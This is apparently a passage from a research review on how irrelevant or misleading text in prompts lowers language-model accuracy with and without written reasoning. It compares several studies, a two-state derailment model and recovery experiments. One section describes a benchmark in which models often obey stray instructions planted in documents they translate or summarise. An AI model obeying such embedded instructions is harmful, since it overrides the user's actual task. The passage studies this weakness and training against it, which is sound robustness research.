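The snippet lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with thinking on, a little less than twice the loss with thinking off. The gap is wider when measured in odds, because the snippet raised the odds of error by 42% with thinking on and by only 7% with thinking off. If it had raised the odds by 7% in both modes, accuracy with thinking on would have fallen by only about 0.3 points.

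The choice of scale also affects how certain the result looks. If the four runs were independent samples, the asymmetry of 0.66 points would have a standard error of 0.69, so it could easily be zero, but on a log-odds scale the difference between the modes would be nearly three standard errors. Because all the runs used the same questions, the real uncertainty is probably smaller on both scales.

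Which mode is hurt more can depend on which of the two scales is used. In the test by Qu and Gomes, filler with numbers made Llama-3.3-70B lose more points when it answered directly than when it reasoned in writing, but the filler multiplied the odds of error by only 1.5 for direct answers, compared with 2.2 for written reasoning.

Users can see from points how many more answers will be wrong. Odds are more useful for finding out whether a distraction affects one mode more, although they do not correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. An asymmetry that appears on both scales, like Qwen's with misleading snippets, is easier to believe than one that appears on only one.

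### Losing more and ending up worse

Even a large asymmetry does not mean that users should turn thinking off. Call the accuracy with reasoning minus the accuracy without it the lead. Rearranging the definition of the asymmetry then gives

asymmetry = lead on clean prompts − lead on distracted prompts.

Distracting prompts make reasoning less accurate than direct answering only if the asymmetry, the extra accuracy that reasoning loses, is larger than reasoning's lead on clean prompts. Qwen was 9.9 points more accurate with thinking on than off on clean questions, and still 3.7 points more accurate with the first misleading snippet. The asymmetry was therefore 6.2 points, smaller than the 9.9-point lead.

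Zhao and colleagues tested both models on clean questions and with twelve arrangements of snippets. Thinking gave higher accuracy in 25 of the 26 comparisons. The exception was Hunyuan with both misleading snippets at once, which scored 62.5% with thinking and 63.6% without. Thinking had led by 13.0 points on clean questions, but the two snippets lowered accuracy by 14.1 points more with thinking than without.

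When choosing a mode, accuracy on distracted prompts matters more than the asymmetry. The asymmetry matters when someone relies on a model's score from clean prompts alone. With thinking on, Qwen's clean score of 96% overestimates its accuracy with a misleading snippet by 16 to 19 points. With thinking off, the clean score overestimates it by 10 to 12 points.

Thinking can also lead to wrong answers when no text is added to the prompt. On clean questions, Hunyuan got 20.5% right only with thinking and 7.5% right only without it. Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions the models got right only without thinking, the models' traces often over-analysed a minor detail or applied a rule where it did not belong. These traces came from clean prompts, so they do not explain the snippets' effect, but they show that some errors in a distracted trace might have happened without the distraction.

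### Red herrings in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested the effects of distraction and a request for reasoning on a much harder set of sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Akimitsu added a red herring to each problem, a passage that looks relevant but is not needed, typically 37 words in a problem of about 226. Thirty-eight models answered four versions of every problem, with and without the red herring and with and without the added sentence "Provide a complete explanation." Each model answered each version five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

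When models were not asked for an explanation, the red herring lowered their accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, a drop of 11.6 points. When they were asked for one, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 49.1%, a drop of 13.1 points. Akimitsu's statistical model, which accounts for differences between models and between problems, estimates the difference between the two drops at 1.4 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the true difference could well be zero. The relative drop was 21% in both conditions. On problems with the red herring, models were still 5.5 points more accurate when asked for an explanation.

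This is weaker evidence against an asymmetry than it seems, because the two conditions were not very different. The models explained their answers 58% of the time without being asked and 93% of the time when asked. If explained and unexplained answers come from similar problems and the explanation comes before the answer, neither of which is certain, this mixture shrinks the measured asymmetry to 0.93 − 0.58 = 0.35 of its true size, as it does with requested direct answers. The measured 1.4 points would then correspond to a true asymmetry of about 4 points, and the 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 4 points would become about −3 to 11. Seventeen of the models also reason by default before they reply, so they were not answering directly in either condition. There could therefore still be a substantial asymmetry between written reasoning and truly direct answers.

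Without the request, the red herring also reduced the share of answers that the models explained, from 61.2% on clean problems to 55.3% on distracted ones. On clean problems, the request raised the share of explained answers by 32 points and accuracy by 7 points, or about 0.22 points of accuracy for each point of explanation. At that rate, the drop in explanations would account for about 1.3 of the 11.6 points of accuracy lost without the request. The red herring's direct effect on those answers would then be a little over 10 points, and the asymmetry would be larger than it appears.

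Akimitsu also compared types of model. The red herring lowered scores by 11.4 points in the models that reason by default, 12.8 in those that can reason but do not by default, and 13.9 in the five that have no reasoning mode. These differences are well within the range of chance, and the reasoning models also differ from the others in age, size and training.

Reasoning did affect how the models failed. With the red herring, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often across the five attempts. Models without a reasoning mode became more consistent but less accurate, so they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Sampling several answers and checking for disagreement would therefore be more likely to reveal the problem in a reasoning model.

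### Stray instructions in a document

Distractions can also look like instructions. A document that a user wants translated might contain a note to revise a paragraph or a leftover line such as "Output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models obey such fragments or treat them as part of the text. Each item in its benchmark, DistractionIF, pairs a task, such as translating or summarising, with a reference text that contains three stray instructions. A reply passes only if it does the task, keeps the right format and obeys none of the stray instructions. GPT-4o marked the replies, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of the models they selected.

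In the Qwen3 family, thinking lowered the pass rate of the dense models, which use the whole network for every token and have up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the pass rate of all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and have 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters.

Su and colleagues suggest that thinking helps once a model is large enough to filter its own reasoning. But size alone is an unlikely explanation, because thinking hurt the dense models up to 32 billion parameters and helped a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. That model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. The models may also differ in their training. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of network type from that of scale, because no dense Qwen3 model is as large as the biggest mixture-of-experts ones.

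Models were also distracted with thinking off. The pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 37.6% for the largest. Larger models generally follow instructions better, and that may include instructions they should ignore. To investigate, the researchers measured each dense model's perplexity on a set of distracted replies and a set of correct ones. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The perplexity of the distracted replies was 2.24 times that of the correct ones for the smallest model and 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model.

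This result suggests that larger models are almost as inclined to obey a stray instruction as to ignore it, but writing style could also explain it. All the distracted replies came from the largest Qwen3 model, while the correct ones came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A larger Qwen model might assign the distracted replies a higher probability simply because they resemble its own style. The pass rates do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that size can make distraction worse.

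DistractionIF cannot show how much distraction lowers a model's performance, because it has no clean version of the reference texts for comparison. A model might instead fail because it cannot do the task, or because thinking changes the format of its reply. Even with thinking off, the model does not give a direct answer in the usual sense. A translation is a long text, so a stray instruction that affects its opening can shape the rest.

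Training can reduce this weakness. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples with rewards for doing the task and resisting the stray instructions. The model's pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and the text were in the same message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

### Evidence that reasoning can protect

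In some tests, models that reason at length handle distractions better, but longer reasoning can lower accuracy on counting tasks with distractors. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber gave models 306 questions about a user's past conversations. The long version of the prompt had about 113,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant chat, and the short version had about 300 tokens of relevant text. Turning thinking on improved accuracy with both versions, but the models still did worse with the long one. For the Claude models, much of this gap came from replies that the information was missing, rather than from being led to a wrong answer. A long irrelevant context can also shorten the reasoning trace, which would limit how much thinking can help.

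Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, compared reasoning models with ordinary models on arithmetic problems in Bangla. They added to the problems quantities that belonged to other people, irrelevant properties of objects, or events that had no effect, such as a purchase someone planned but did not make. Five ordinary models reasoned step by step after seeing five worked examples, while two Qwen3 models wrote long reasoning traces. The ordinary models lost between 3.2 and 40.7 points across two sets of problems, and the reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens.

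The model with the smallest loss, 3.2 points, had solved only 26.4% of the clean problems in that set, so it had little accuracy to lose. Comparing the strongest model of each type is fairer, but the result depends on whether the loss is measured in points or in odds of error. On one set of problems, Qwen3-8B fell from 88.0% to 70.5%, and Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model from Google, fell from 76.8% to 54.3%. Qwen lost 5 points less, but its odds of error increased by a factor of 3.1, compared with 2.8 for Gemma. On the other set, Qwen did better on both measures.

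Both kinds of model wrote out their reasoning, so the experiment compares long traces with shorter ones and doesn't test direct answers. The models also differ in more than trace length. Qwen3's developers trained it heavily on mathematics, which could make it better at spotting irrelevant quantities however much it writes.

Al Nazi and colleagues' method provides better evidence that writing can protect a model from distractions. Instead of reasoning in ordinary sentences, the model writes a graph of the calculation and labels each quantity as relevant or as a distractor. A program then computes the answer from the graph. The researchers trained one version of Gemma 3 12B to write these labels and another to write the same graphs without them. On one set of clean problems, accuracy was 76.8% with labels and 76.2% without. On the problems with distractions, it was 65.4% with labels and 60.4%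 without. Distractions therefore lowered accuracy by about 16 points without the labels, and requiring the model to label what was irrelevant prevented about 4 points of that drop. A model reasoning in ordinary sentences can also write down what is irrelevant, but nothing requires it to.

Neither reasoning models nor ordinary models had a clear advantage on logic puzzles. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models a chain of four "if A then B" rules, surrounded by 1 to 128 irrelevant rules, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The seven ordinary models had at most 128 tokens for their replies, and the nine reasoning models had thousands. Three of the ordinary models and four of the reasoning models fell below 95% accuracy at some point. Two versions of Gemma 4 12B, one in each group, stayed at or above 95% throughout.

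The differences between individual models are hard to interpret because each model answered only 20 puzzles for each number of irrelevant rules. A score of 80%, the lowest result with 128 irrelevant rules, has a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, scored lower, at 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, and the researchers did not test it on longer prompts after that.

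The right answer in this test was also always "True", so a model that answered "True" out of habit would get a perfect score without following the chain. The ordinary models may have done this to some extent. When Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, all seven ordinary models scored at or near zero and usually answered "True". The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The prompt gave no instructions for conflicting rules, so the test partly measures how a model interprets the options. But the results also suggest that some short answers looked resistant to distraction only because the models made little use of the rules.

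### The costs side by side

None of these experiments combined distraction with a forced direct answer. Lei and colleagues forced direct answers without adding distractions, and the other experiments with distractions let the models do some reasoning. The closest comparisons are by Zhao and colleagues and by Akimitsu, who tested the same models in both conditions and also measured accuracy on clean prompts. In the table, a negative accuracy loss means that the added text raised accuracy. The losses for the logic puzzles are calculated by assuming perfect accuracy without irrelevant rules, which the models nearly achieved on clean chains.

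| Study and models | Added text | "Off" condition | Cost off (points) | Cost on (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Irrelevant snippet | Thinking mode disabled | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Same study, Qwen3-8B | Misleading snippet | Thinking mode disabled | 10.2 to 12.0 | 16.4 to 18.9 |
| Same study, Hunyuan-7B | Irrelevant snippet | Thinking mode disabled | −3.2 to −2.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
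| Same study, Hunyuan-7B | Misleading snippet | Thinking mode disabled | 0.4 to 6.6 | 11.9 to 14.5 |
| Akimitsu, 38 models | Red herring | No explanation requested, but 58% of answers had one | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Su and colleagues, Qwen3 family | Stray instructions | Thinking mode disabled | No clean prompts | No clean prompts |
| Al Nazi and colleagues, seven models | Irrelevant quantities and events | None: different models, with shorter written reasoning | 3.2 to 40.7 | 14.2 to 19.9 |
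| Islam and colleagues, sixteen models | Up to 128 irrelevant rules | Different models, with replies of at most 128 tokens | 0 to 20 | 0 to 35 |

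## How a distraction written into the trace spreads

A distraction may do more harm when a model reasons in writing because it can derail the reasoning trace, and a model forced to answer directly writes no trace. How much a derailed trace hurts the answer depends largely on whether the model drops the distraction before it answers.

### From a mention to a wrong answer

The reasoning starts to go wrong when the model mentions the distraction, such as Liz's peaches in the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples. The model then treats the peaches as a premise, for example by writing that three children have fruit, and adds them to the total. Later steps can use that total as if it were correct.

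Developers can try to interrupt this process at each point. They can try to keep a model from mentioning distractions by training it on distracted problems whose worked solutions leave the distractions out. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, using 30,000 synthetic problems of up to 15 steps. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. A version trained on clean problems solved 82.0% of clean test problems but only 35.9% of distracted ones. A version trained on the most heavily distracted problems solved 82.3% of clean problems and 78.0% of distracted ones, which reduced the gap from 46 points to about 4.

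Mentioning the peaches does no harm if the model then writes that they are irrelevant. In Al Nazi and colleagues' calculation graphs, the model has to make this judgment for each quantity, labeling it as relevant or not.

Software can score each step as the model writes it to catch bad calculations. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained a second network to tell sound partial solutions from ones with irrelevant quantities or wrong arithmetic, and used its scores to choose which of several candidate steps to continue from. For the model trained on heavy distraction, this raised the score by only 1.5 points on problems of familiar length, but from 18.6% to 24.2% on problems longer than any in its training data.

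Software can also delete the bad text from the model's context. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model writes a command to backtrack, and the software removes the failed steps and can leave a short note about what went wrong. This only helps if the model notices the problem. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models could repair a faulty trace when told where the mistake was, but could not find it themselves. Reasoning models have become much better at finding mistakes. In tests from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), GPT-4 located the first error in 44% of multistep arithmetic traces, and OpenAI's o3 in 91%.

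### A two-state model

A simple model shows how small risks at each step add up. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a trace is always either on track or derailed, and that it starts on track. At each step, a trace on track adopts the distraction with probability a, and a derailed trace recovers with probability r. If p(n) is the probability that the trace is derailed after n steps, then

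p(n + 1) = p(n) × (1 − r) + [1 − p(n)] × a.

Starting from p(0) = 0, this gives

p(n) = a/(a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)^n].

With a = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the probability is 1% after one step and about 12% after 20, and it levels off at about 17%. Without recovery (r = 0), it reaches 63% after 100 steps and keeps rising towards 100%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for ordinary errors. If each of N steps fails independently with probability ε and nothing repairs a failure, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − ε)^N. A similar build-up happens in agents that keep reading the results of their own tool calls.

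The long-run level depends only on the ratio of r to a. Doubling r lowers it from 17% to 9%, and halving a has the same effect. A model that recovers quickly can therefore write a long trace fairly safely, even if distractions often get into it.

A direct answer has at most one written step, the answer itself, so a distraction has little chance to spread. But the network has to do all the work before that step, so its chance of going wrong there could be much higher than 1%. The distraction can also cause errors while the network reads the prompt, which this model of errors doesn't include.

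The model also leaves out the useful reasoning that accumulates as a trace gets longer. Suppose that a trace on track leads to the right answer 30% of the time after one step and 90% of the time after 20, while a derailed trace is always wrong. With a = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the distraction lowers accuracy from 30% to 29.7% after one step and from 90% to 79.4% after 20. The drop is more than 10 points larger for the longer trace, but that trace is still far more accurate.

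Another simplification is that a trace recovers as easily after fifty steps off track as after one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which models reasoning in a similar way, treats how well its model fits real traces as an open empirical question. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) acknowledges that models of this kind cannot perfectly capture how language models reason.

### Recovering from unhelpful thoughts

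Researchers can measure recovery directly by putting a model off track and seeing whether it returns. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this by pairing 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding with unhelpful text in the style of a reasoning trace. Some of the text was empty rambling, and some was a solution to an unrelated question, such as one about photosynthesis when the task was to evaluate a polynomial. Other text was a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or a solution to the right question with mistakes. Both are closer to misleading information than to distraction.

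The main tests used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the traces of its larger model R1. The researchers showed the models a question with an unhelpful text and asked whether the text was useful. The large models recognised irrelevant text almost perfectly. The researchers then placed the same texts at the start of the model's thinking block, left the block open and let the model continue. Accuracy fell for every type of text, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

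Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar trend. This may be because larger models are better at continuing whatever text is already in their trace.

The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after these short insertions. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant reasoning. It checked its work in 29 of the 30, but it checked steps within the wrong problem and didn't identify the problem itself as wrong. The researchers also read 30 successes. The model identified the mix-up during its thinking in 16 of them, and in 9 it reasoned from scratch in the reply after the thinking block. The other 5 were lucky guesses.

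Prompting the models to check their work helped only partly. Telling them to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was an incorrect solution or a complete trace about an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points for the other types of text. Even with the larger gains, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

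Von Recum and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They took correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models, cut each at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the last step before the cut. Some changes added a false step or an invented mathematical fact. Others replaced the step with a Wikipedia paragraph, or with a sentence that began to reason about an unrelated topic. The model that had written the trace then continued it eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all problems in at least five of the eight attempts, and larger models generally did better.

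In one example, the trace for a problem about a two-digit number suddenly turned to bias in machine learning. The model wrote a little about facial recognition, then wrote that it had gone off track and returned to the number. Expressions of doubt like this became more common after the changes and usually went back to their normal rate within about five sentences.

Models need extra text to recover from a distraction. With a Wikipedia paragraph in the trace, the median model's trace grew by about 158%, not counting the paragraph itself. A tight limit on reply length would have turned some of these recoveries into failures.

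### Why the recovery results differ

The two experiments used several of the same DeepSeek models, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. The amount of inserted text probably explains much of it. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step, whereas Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted anywhere from a tenth of an irrelevant trace to the whole trace. The models in von Recum's experiment had also already written some sound reasoning they could return to, while in the other experiment the trace began with the unhelpful text.

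The experiments also chose and scored problems differently. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all the models had solved, and their main score is lenient because it requires only five correct answers in eight attempts. A model with a 10% chance of error on each attempt would still pass 99.5% of the time. Leniency is not the whole explanation, though, because on logic problems with one false step inserted, seven of the nine models were right in at least 95% of individual attempts.

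The results agree more when the experiments' conditions are more similar. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, adding "Wait" after an unrelated thought at the 10% point of the trace raised the share of logic problems counted as solved by an average of 20.5 percentage points across the models. The average share without "Wait" must therefore have been at most 79.5%, so an irrelevant thought near the start of a trace did substantial harm in this experiment too. The gain shrank to 6.7 points at the 90% point, and for false steps it was below 1 point throughout.

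*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that the length of the insertion matters. It tests 15 models by inserting stretches of distracting reasoning into their work, by default a fifth of a whole distracting trace. The models recovered more often on easier questions. Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 41% of cases on questions it normally solved once in eight attempts, and in 91% on those it always solved. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model recovered in only 57% of cases on questions it always solved, but in von Recum's logic test it was right 94% of the time after one false step. Two models with 32 billion parameters recovered in only 15% and 29% of cases on questions they always solved, so size does not guarantee recovery.

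These findings mean that r varies within a single model. It seems to fall as the amount of irrelevant text in the trace grows, and to rise with the amount of sound reasoning. The two-state model also wrongly predicts that an early derailment should do less harm than a late one, because the trace has more steps in which to recover. With r = 0.05, a trace that is off track at the start has a 78% chance of being off track after 5 steps and a 41% chance after 20. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, early changes did more harm, perhaps because so little of the solution had been written.

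### Recovering from a model's own errors

All of these experiments inserted text that the model had not generated. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied models' recovery from their own mistakes. He tested four models without a thinking mode on mathematics problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. An AI judge found the first wrong step in each failed trace. Theron cut the trace there and had the model generate several continuations.

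Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer in 21% of the continuations, Llama-3.1-8B in 13%, Mistral-7B in 7% and Phi-4 in 3%. If we assume that five steps remained after the error, the chance of recovering at each step would be between 0.6% and 4.7%. The models had also rated their confidence after every step, and the average rating at the wrong step was still between 95% and 99.9%.

When Theron added a note to the trace that the step seemed to contain an error, the recovery rates rose to 37%, 35%, 13% and 43%. Phi-4 could therefore repair many errors that it had not noticed. However, the note identified the location of the mistake, and a distracted model would not have that information.

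Making a model doubt its reasoning can also do harm. In another condition, Theron replaced the model's confidence rating with 10% and told it to re-examine its work whenever the rating was low. Compared with a rating of 95%, this raised Llama's recovery rate after real errors from 17% to 33%, but lowered its accuracy on traces that had been sound so far from 76% to 53%. In the two-state model, more doubt raises r but also sends more good traces off track. Such warnings would improve Llama's overall accuracy only if at least 59% of them pointed to real errors, while for Qwen 28% would be enough.

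### Wrong quantities and wrong arithmetic

A distraction could make a model use the wrong quantities or miscalculate with the right ones. GSM-DC, a synthetic benchmark by Yang, Huang and colleagues, measures these errors separately. Each problem is a network of quantities, such as the numbers of shops on several campuses, and only one path through the network leads to the answer. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use every required quantity and no others, whether or not the numbers are correct. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct.

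On distracted problems of up to 15 steps, the small Llama model trained on clean problems had a path accuracy of 41.3% and a step accuracy of 35.9%. It followed the wrong path in 58.7% of problems, and in another 5.4% it followed the right path but made an arithmetic error. Most of its failures involved the choice of quantities, as one would expect from derailment.

Of the solutions that followed the right path, 13% contained an arithmetic error, compared with 2% for a model trained on distracted problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that distractions affect arithmetic as well as path choice. That is plausible, but they don't report path accuracy for clean problems, so some of these errors might have occurred without the distractions.

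Distractions also did more harm on problems that needed more steps. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distraction to 19% with fifteen, and accuracy declined less steeply on shorter problems. This is consistent with each extra step giving the model another chance to go wrong, although longer problems are also harder in other ways.

Final-answer accuracy fell less than step accuracy, so the drops in step accuracy overstate the number of extra wrong answers. The calculations use only the numbers 0 to 4, starting again from 0 after 4, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time and a model can give the right answer after a faulty step. The benchmark can show that distractions enter written solutions, but it can't show that writing makes the damage worse because it has no direct-answer condition.

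### When a trace mentions the distraction

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares models that reason at length with models that do not, using Distract-Bench, a set of 506 questions about images. The researchers added true but irrelevant details to charts, diagrams and photographs, and human experts checked that the right answers had not changed. They tested models that read both images and text, including two base models and six versions with extra training in long reasoning.

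The reasoning versions lost more accuracy in all six comparisons. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, and its five reasoning versions lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The instruction-following version of Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points and the thinking version lost 4.0. When the researchers blurred the images or added noise instead, the reasoning versions were about as robust as their base models, which suggests that they weren't generally worse at seeing the images.

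Some of the individual differences could be due to chance. If the distractions flipped 15% of each model's answers, the difference between two losses would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Of the five Qwen2.5-VL comparisons, only those with Vision-R1 and OpenVLThinker would then be statistically significant. The consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence, although five of the six comparisons share a base model. All the models answered open-ended prompts without being told to be brief, so the base models could also reason in writing.

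Sun and colleagues also checked whether each answer mentioned the added detail. The error rates in the table are calculated from their figures for distracted images.

| Model | Accuracy loss (points) | Answers mentioning the distraction (%) | Wrong when mentioned (%) | Wrong when not mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, base | 6.3 | 19.0 | 47 | 21 |
| Vision-R1, reasoning | 11.1 | 19.0 | 58 | 28 |
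| OpenVLThinker, reasoning | 12.8 | 26.5 | 43 | 26 |
| Qwen3-VL, base | 1.2 | 37.5 | 22 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking | 4.0 | 38.9 | 33 | 10 |

Most reasoning versions mentioned the distraction more often than their base models did, and answers that mentioned it were more often wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 mentioned it in 9% of its correct answers and 53% of its wrong ones. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that distractions disrupt the reasoning.

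However, mentioning a distraction may accompany an error without causing it. When a question is hard, a model may look at more of the image, mention irrelevant details and still get the answer wrong for another reason. A longer answer can also include more mentions. The base models' wrong answers contained more mentions too, so the pattern is not specific to long reasoning. Vision-R1 mentioned distractions exactly as often as its base model but lost 4.8 points more, so the frequency of mentions alone cannot explain its loss.

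### Whether the written steps determine the answer

A mention can cause an error only if the model's answer depends on what the trace contains. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by changing one step in a correct trace, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. They changed numbers or operations in arithmetic problems. In other problems, they inserted errors such as a false statement or a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The model had previously answered all the questions correctly.

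How often the model went on to a wrong answer depended mainly on how hard the task was for it. Google's Gemma-2-9B did so in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the model usually ignored the wrong step and continued with the correct numbers. On harder arithmetic problems, a changed number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

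Some of these figures are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations and attributed a wrong answer to the inserted error in 24%, compared with 44% under the automated labels. Most disagreements came from scoring answers that were words or letters. The arithmetic figure should be more reliable because the answers are whole numbers. The increase with difficulty also appeared within MMLU, where every question has the same format.

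Jia and Mu show that text in the trace can cause a wrong answer, which makes derailment a more plausible explanation of the Distract-Bench results on difficult questions. On easy questions, mentioning the distraction is more likely to be harmless. But most of the errors Jia and Mu inserted were misleading information, and an irrelevant detail gives a model less reason to change its answer. In the same experiment, number changes in counting and true-or-false logic problems often had little to do with the task, and they led to wrong answers only 16% to 19% of the time.

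Errors inserted a quarter of the way through a trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors inserted three quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues found a similar effect of timing. A distraction at the start of a trace may therefore be more harmful than the same distraction later on, even though the model has more steps left to recover.

A small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length followed the inserted errors less often, in 16.8% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard and 2.7% on MMLU. This kind of training can improve recovery, but it also produces longer traces, which give distractions more opportunities to enter. Which effect is larger may differ between models, and Jia and Mu tested none with more than 9 billion parameters.

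A more direct test would use traces that models wrote in response to distracting prompts. Researchers could cut each trace just before it first mentions the distraction, then compare an ordinary continuation from that point with one in which the model is kept from mentioning it. If the mentions cause the errors, the continuations without them should be more accurate.

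## How longer reasoning drifts towards the distraction

A model can set a distraction aside at first and still return to it later in the trace. Topic drift is a gradual shift in the trace from the question to the distraction. If this drift causes errors, a distraction should do more harm the longer the model reasons.

### Counting to two

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues looked for such an effect with questions that need almost no reasoning. In a typical prompt, the user has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits that makes. The answer is always 2. Between the description of the fruit and the final question, the researchers inserted one to five distractions. These were statements with numbers, such as probabilities, in one set of 2,500 questions, and snippets of Python code in another set of 2,500. The researchers named the first set Misleading Math,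 although many of its statements are irrelevant rather than false.

They tested nine reasoning models from 2025, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On the mathematical version, the models were nearly perfect with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. On the version with Python snippets, it fell to about 80%. Each number of distractions was tested with 500 questions, so the standard error is about 1.3 points at 90% accuracy, and chance cannot explain these drops.

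OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the mathematical version, where its accuracy stayed close to 100%, but its traces there were shorter than those of Opus 4, so it may have had less opportunity to drift. On the Python version, o3 improved when asked to reason for longer but remained less accurate than Opus 4.

On the mathematical version, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lost accuracy with longer reasoning only when the prompt contained several distractions. The experiment had no clean prompts, but the prompts with one distraction are a partial substitute. Longer reasoning did these two models little harm on those prompts, so length alone did not cause their loss of accuracy.

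Opus 4 was less accurate with long reasoning than with thinking off, which was rare in the experiments that switched thinking on and off. Reasoning has no accuracy advantage on a question this easy, so it does worse than a short answer if the distraction hurts it even slightly more.

### One trace from start to finish

In one of the prompts, the user has a board game and a video game. The prompt adds a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave the games to whom. It also includes a friend's opinions that more than 38 games in total is highly unlikely and that the number of games is probably divisible by 2. The model then has to calculate how many games there are.

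With thinking off and an instruction to answer directly, Opus 4 still wrote out a short solution. It listed every statement, picked out the one that names the two games and answered 2, then checked that 2 is even and below 38. The "no reasoning" condition therefore only requested a direct answer, and at least in this case the experiment compared short reasoning with long reasoning. The short solution mentioned all the distractions, but none of them led to a wrong answer.

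With a budget of 16,384 thinking tokens, the model answered 26. It first wrote that there are at least two games, and soon considered the simple reading, that there are exactly two. It then returned to the percentages and wrote that such precise numbers might be a sign of something more complex. It looked for an even number below 38 related to them and got 13 × 2 = 26. Later it returned to the answer 2, and even considered that the percentages might describe where the games came from rather than how many there are. But it took the word "calculate" to imply that counting was not enough, and settled on 26.

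The language model reached the right answer early and abandoned it, then did the same again. In the two-state model of derailment, a longer trace allows more useful work but also raises the risk of derailing. Here the useful work was complete within a few lines, so further steps could only add risk.

Gema and colleagues observed that models try to use all the information in the prompt, and that long reasoning gives them more opportunity to do so. They point out that this may be desirable, since the model considers everything the user provides. The prompt also gives the model some reason to doubt the simple answer. Nobody would normally say that two games are unlikely to be more than 38, so the remark suggests that the total is uncertain.

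The researchers also suspected that models associate probabilities and puzzles with difficult problems. To test this, they wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The models often noted the resemblance to the birthday paradox, then tried to apply its solution. Adding distractions to the questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

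### Drift in predicted grades

Another of Gema and colleagues' tasks comes closer to measuring drift than reading traces does. Models predicted the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from records of study time, sleep, stress, exercise and other habits. Study time predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4's reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress.

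One student studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 hours and reported 9 hours of physical activity. The real grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with thinking off, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. Both reasoning traces discussed the exercise and the lack of sleep at length, but the longer one gave them more weight.

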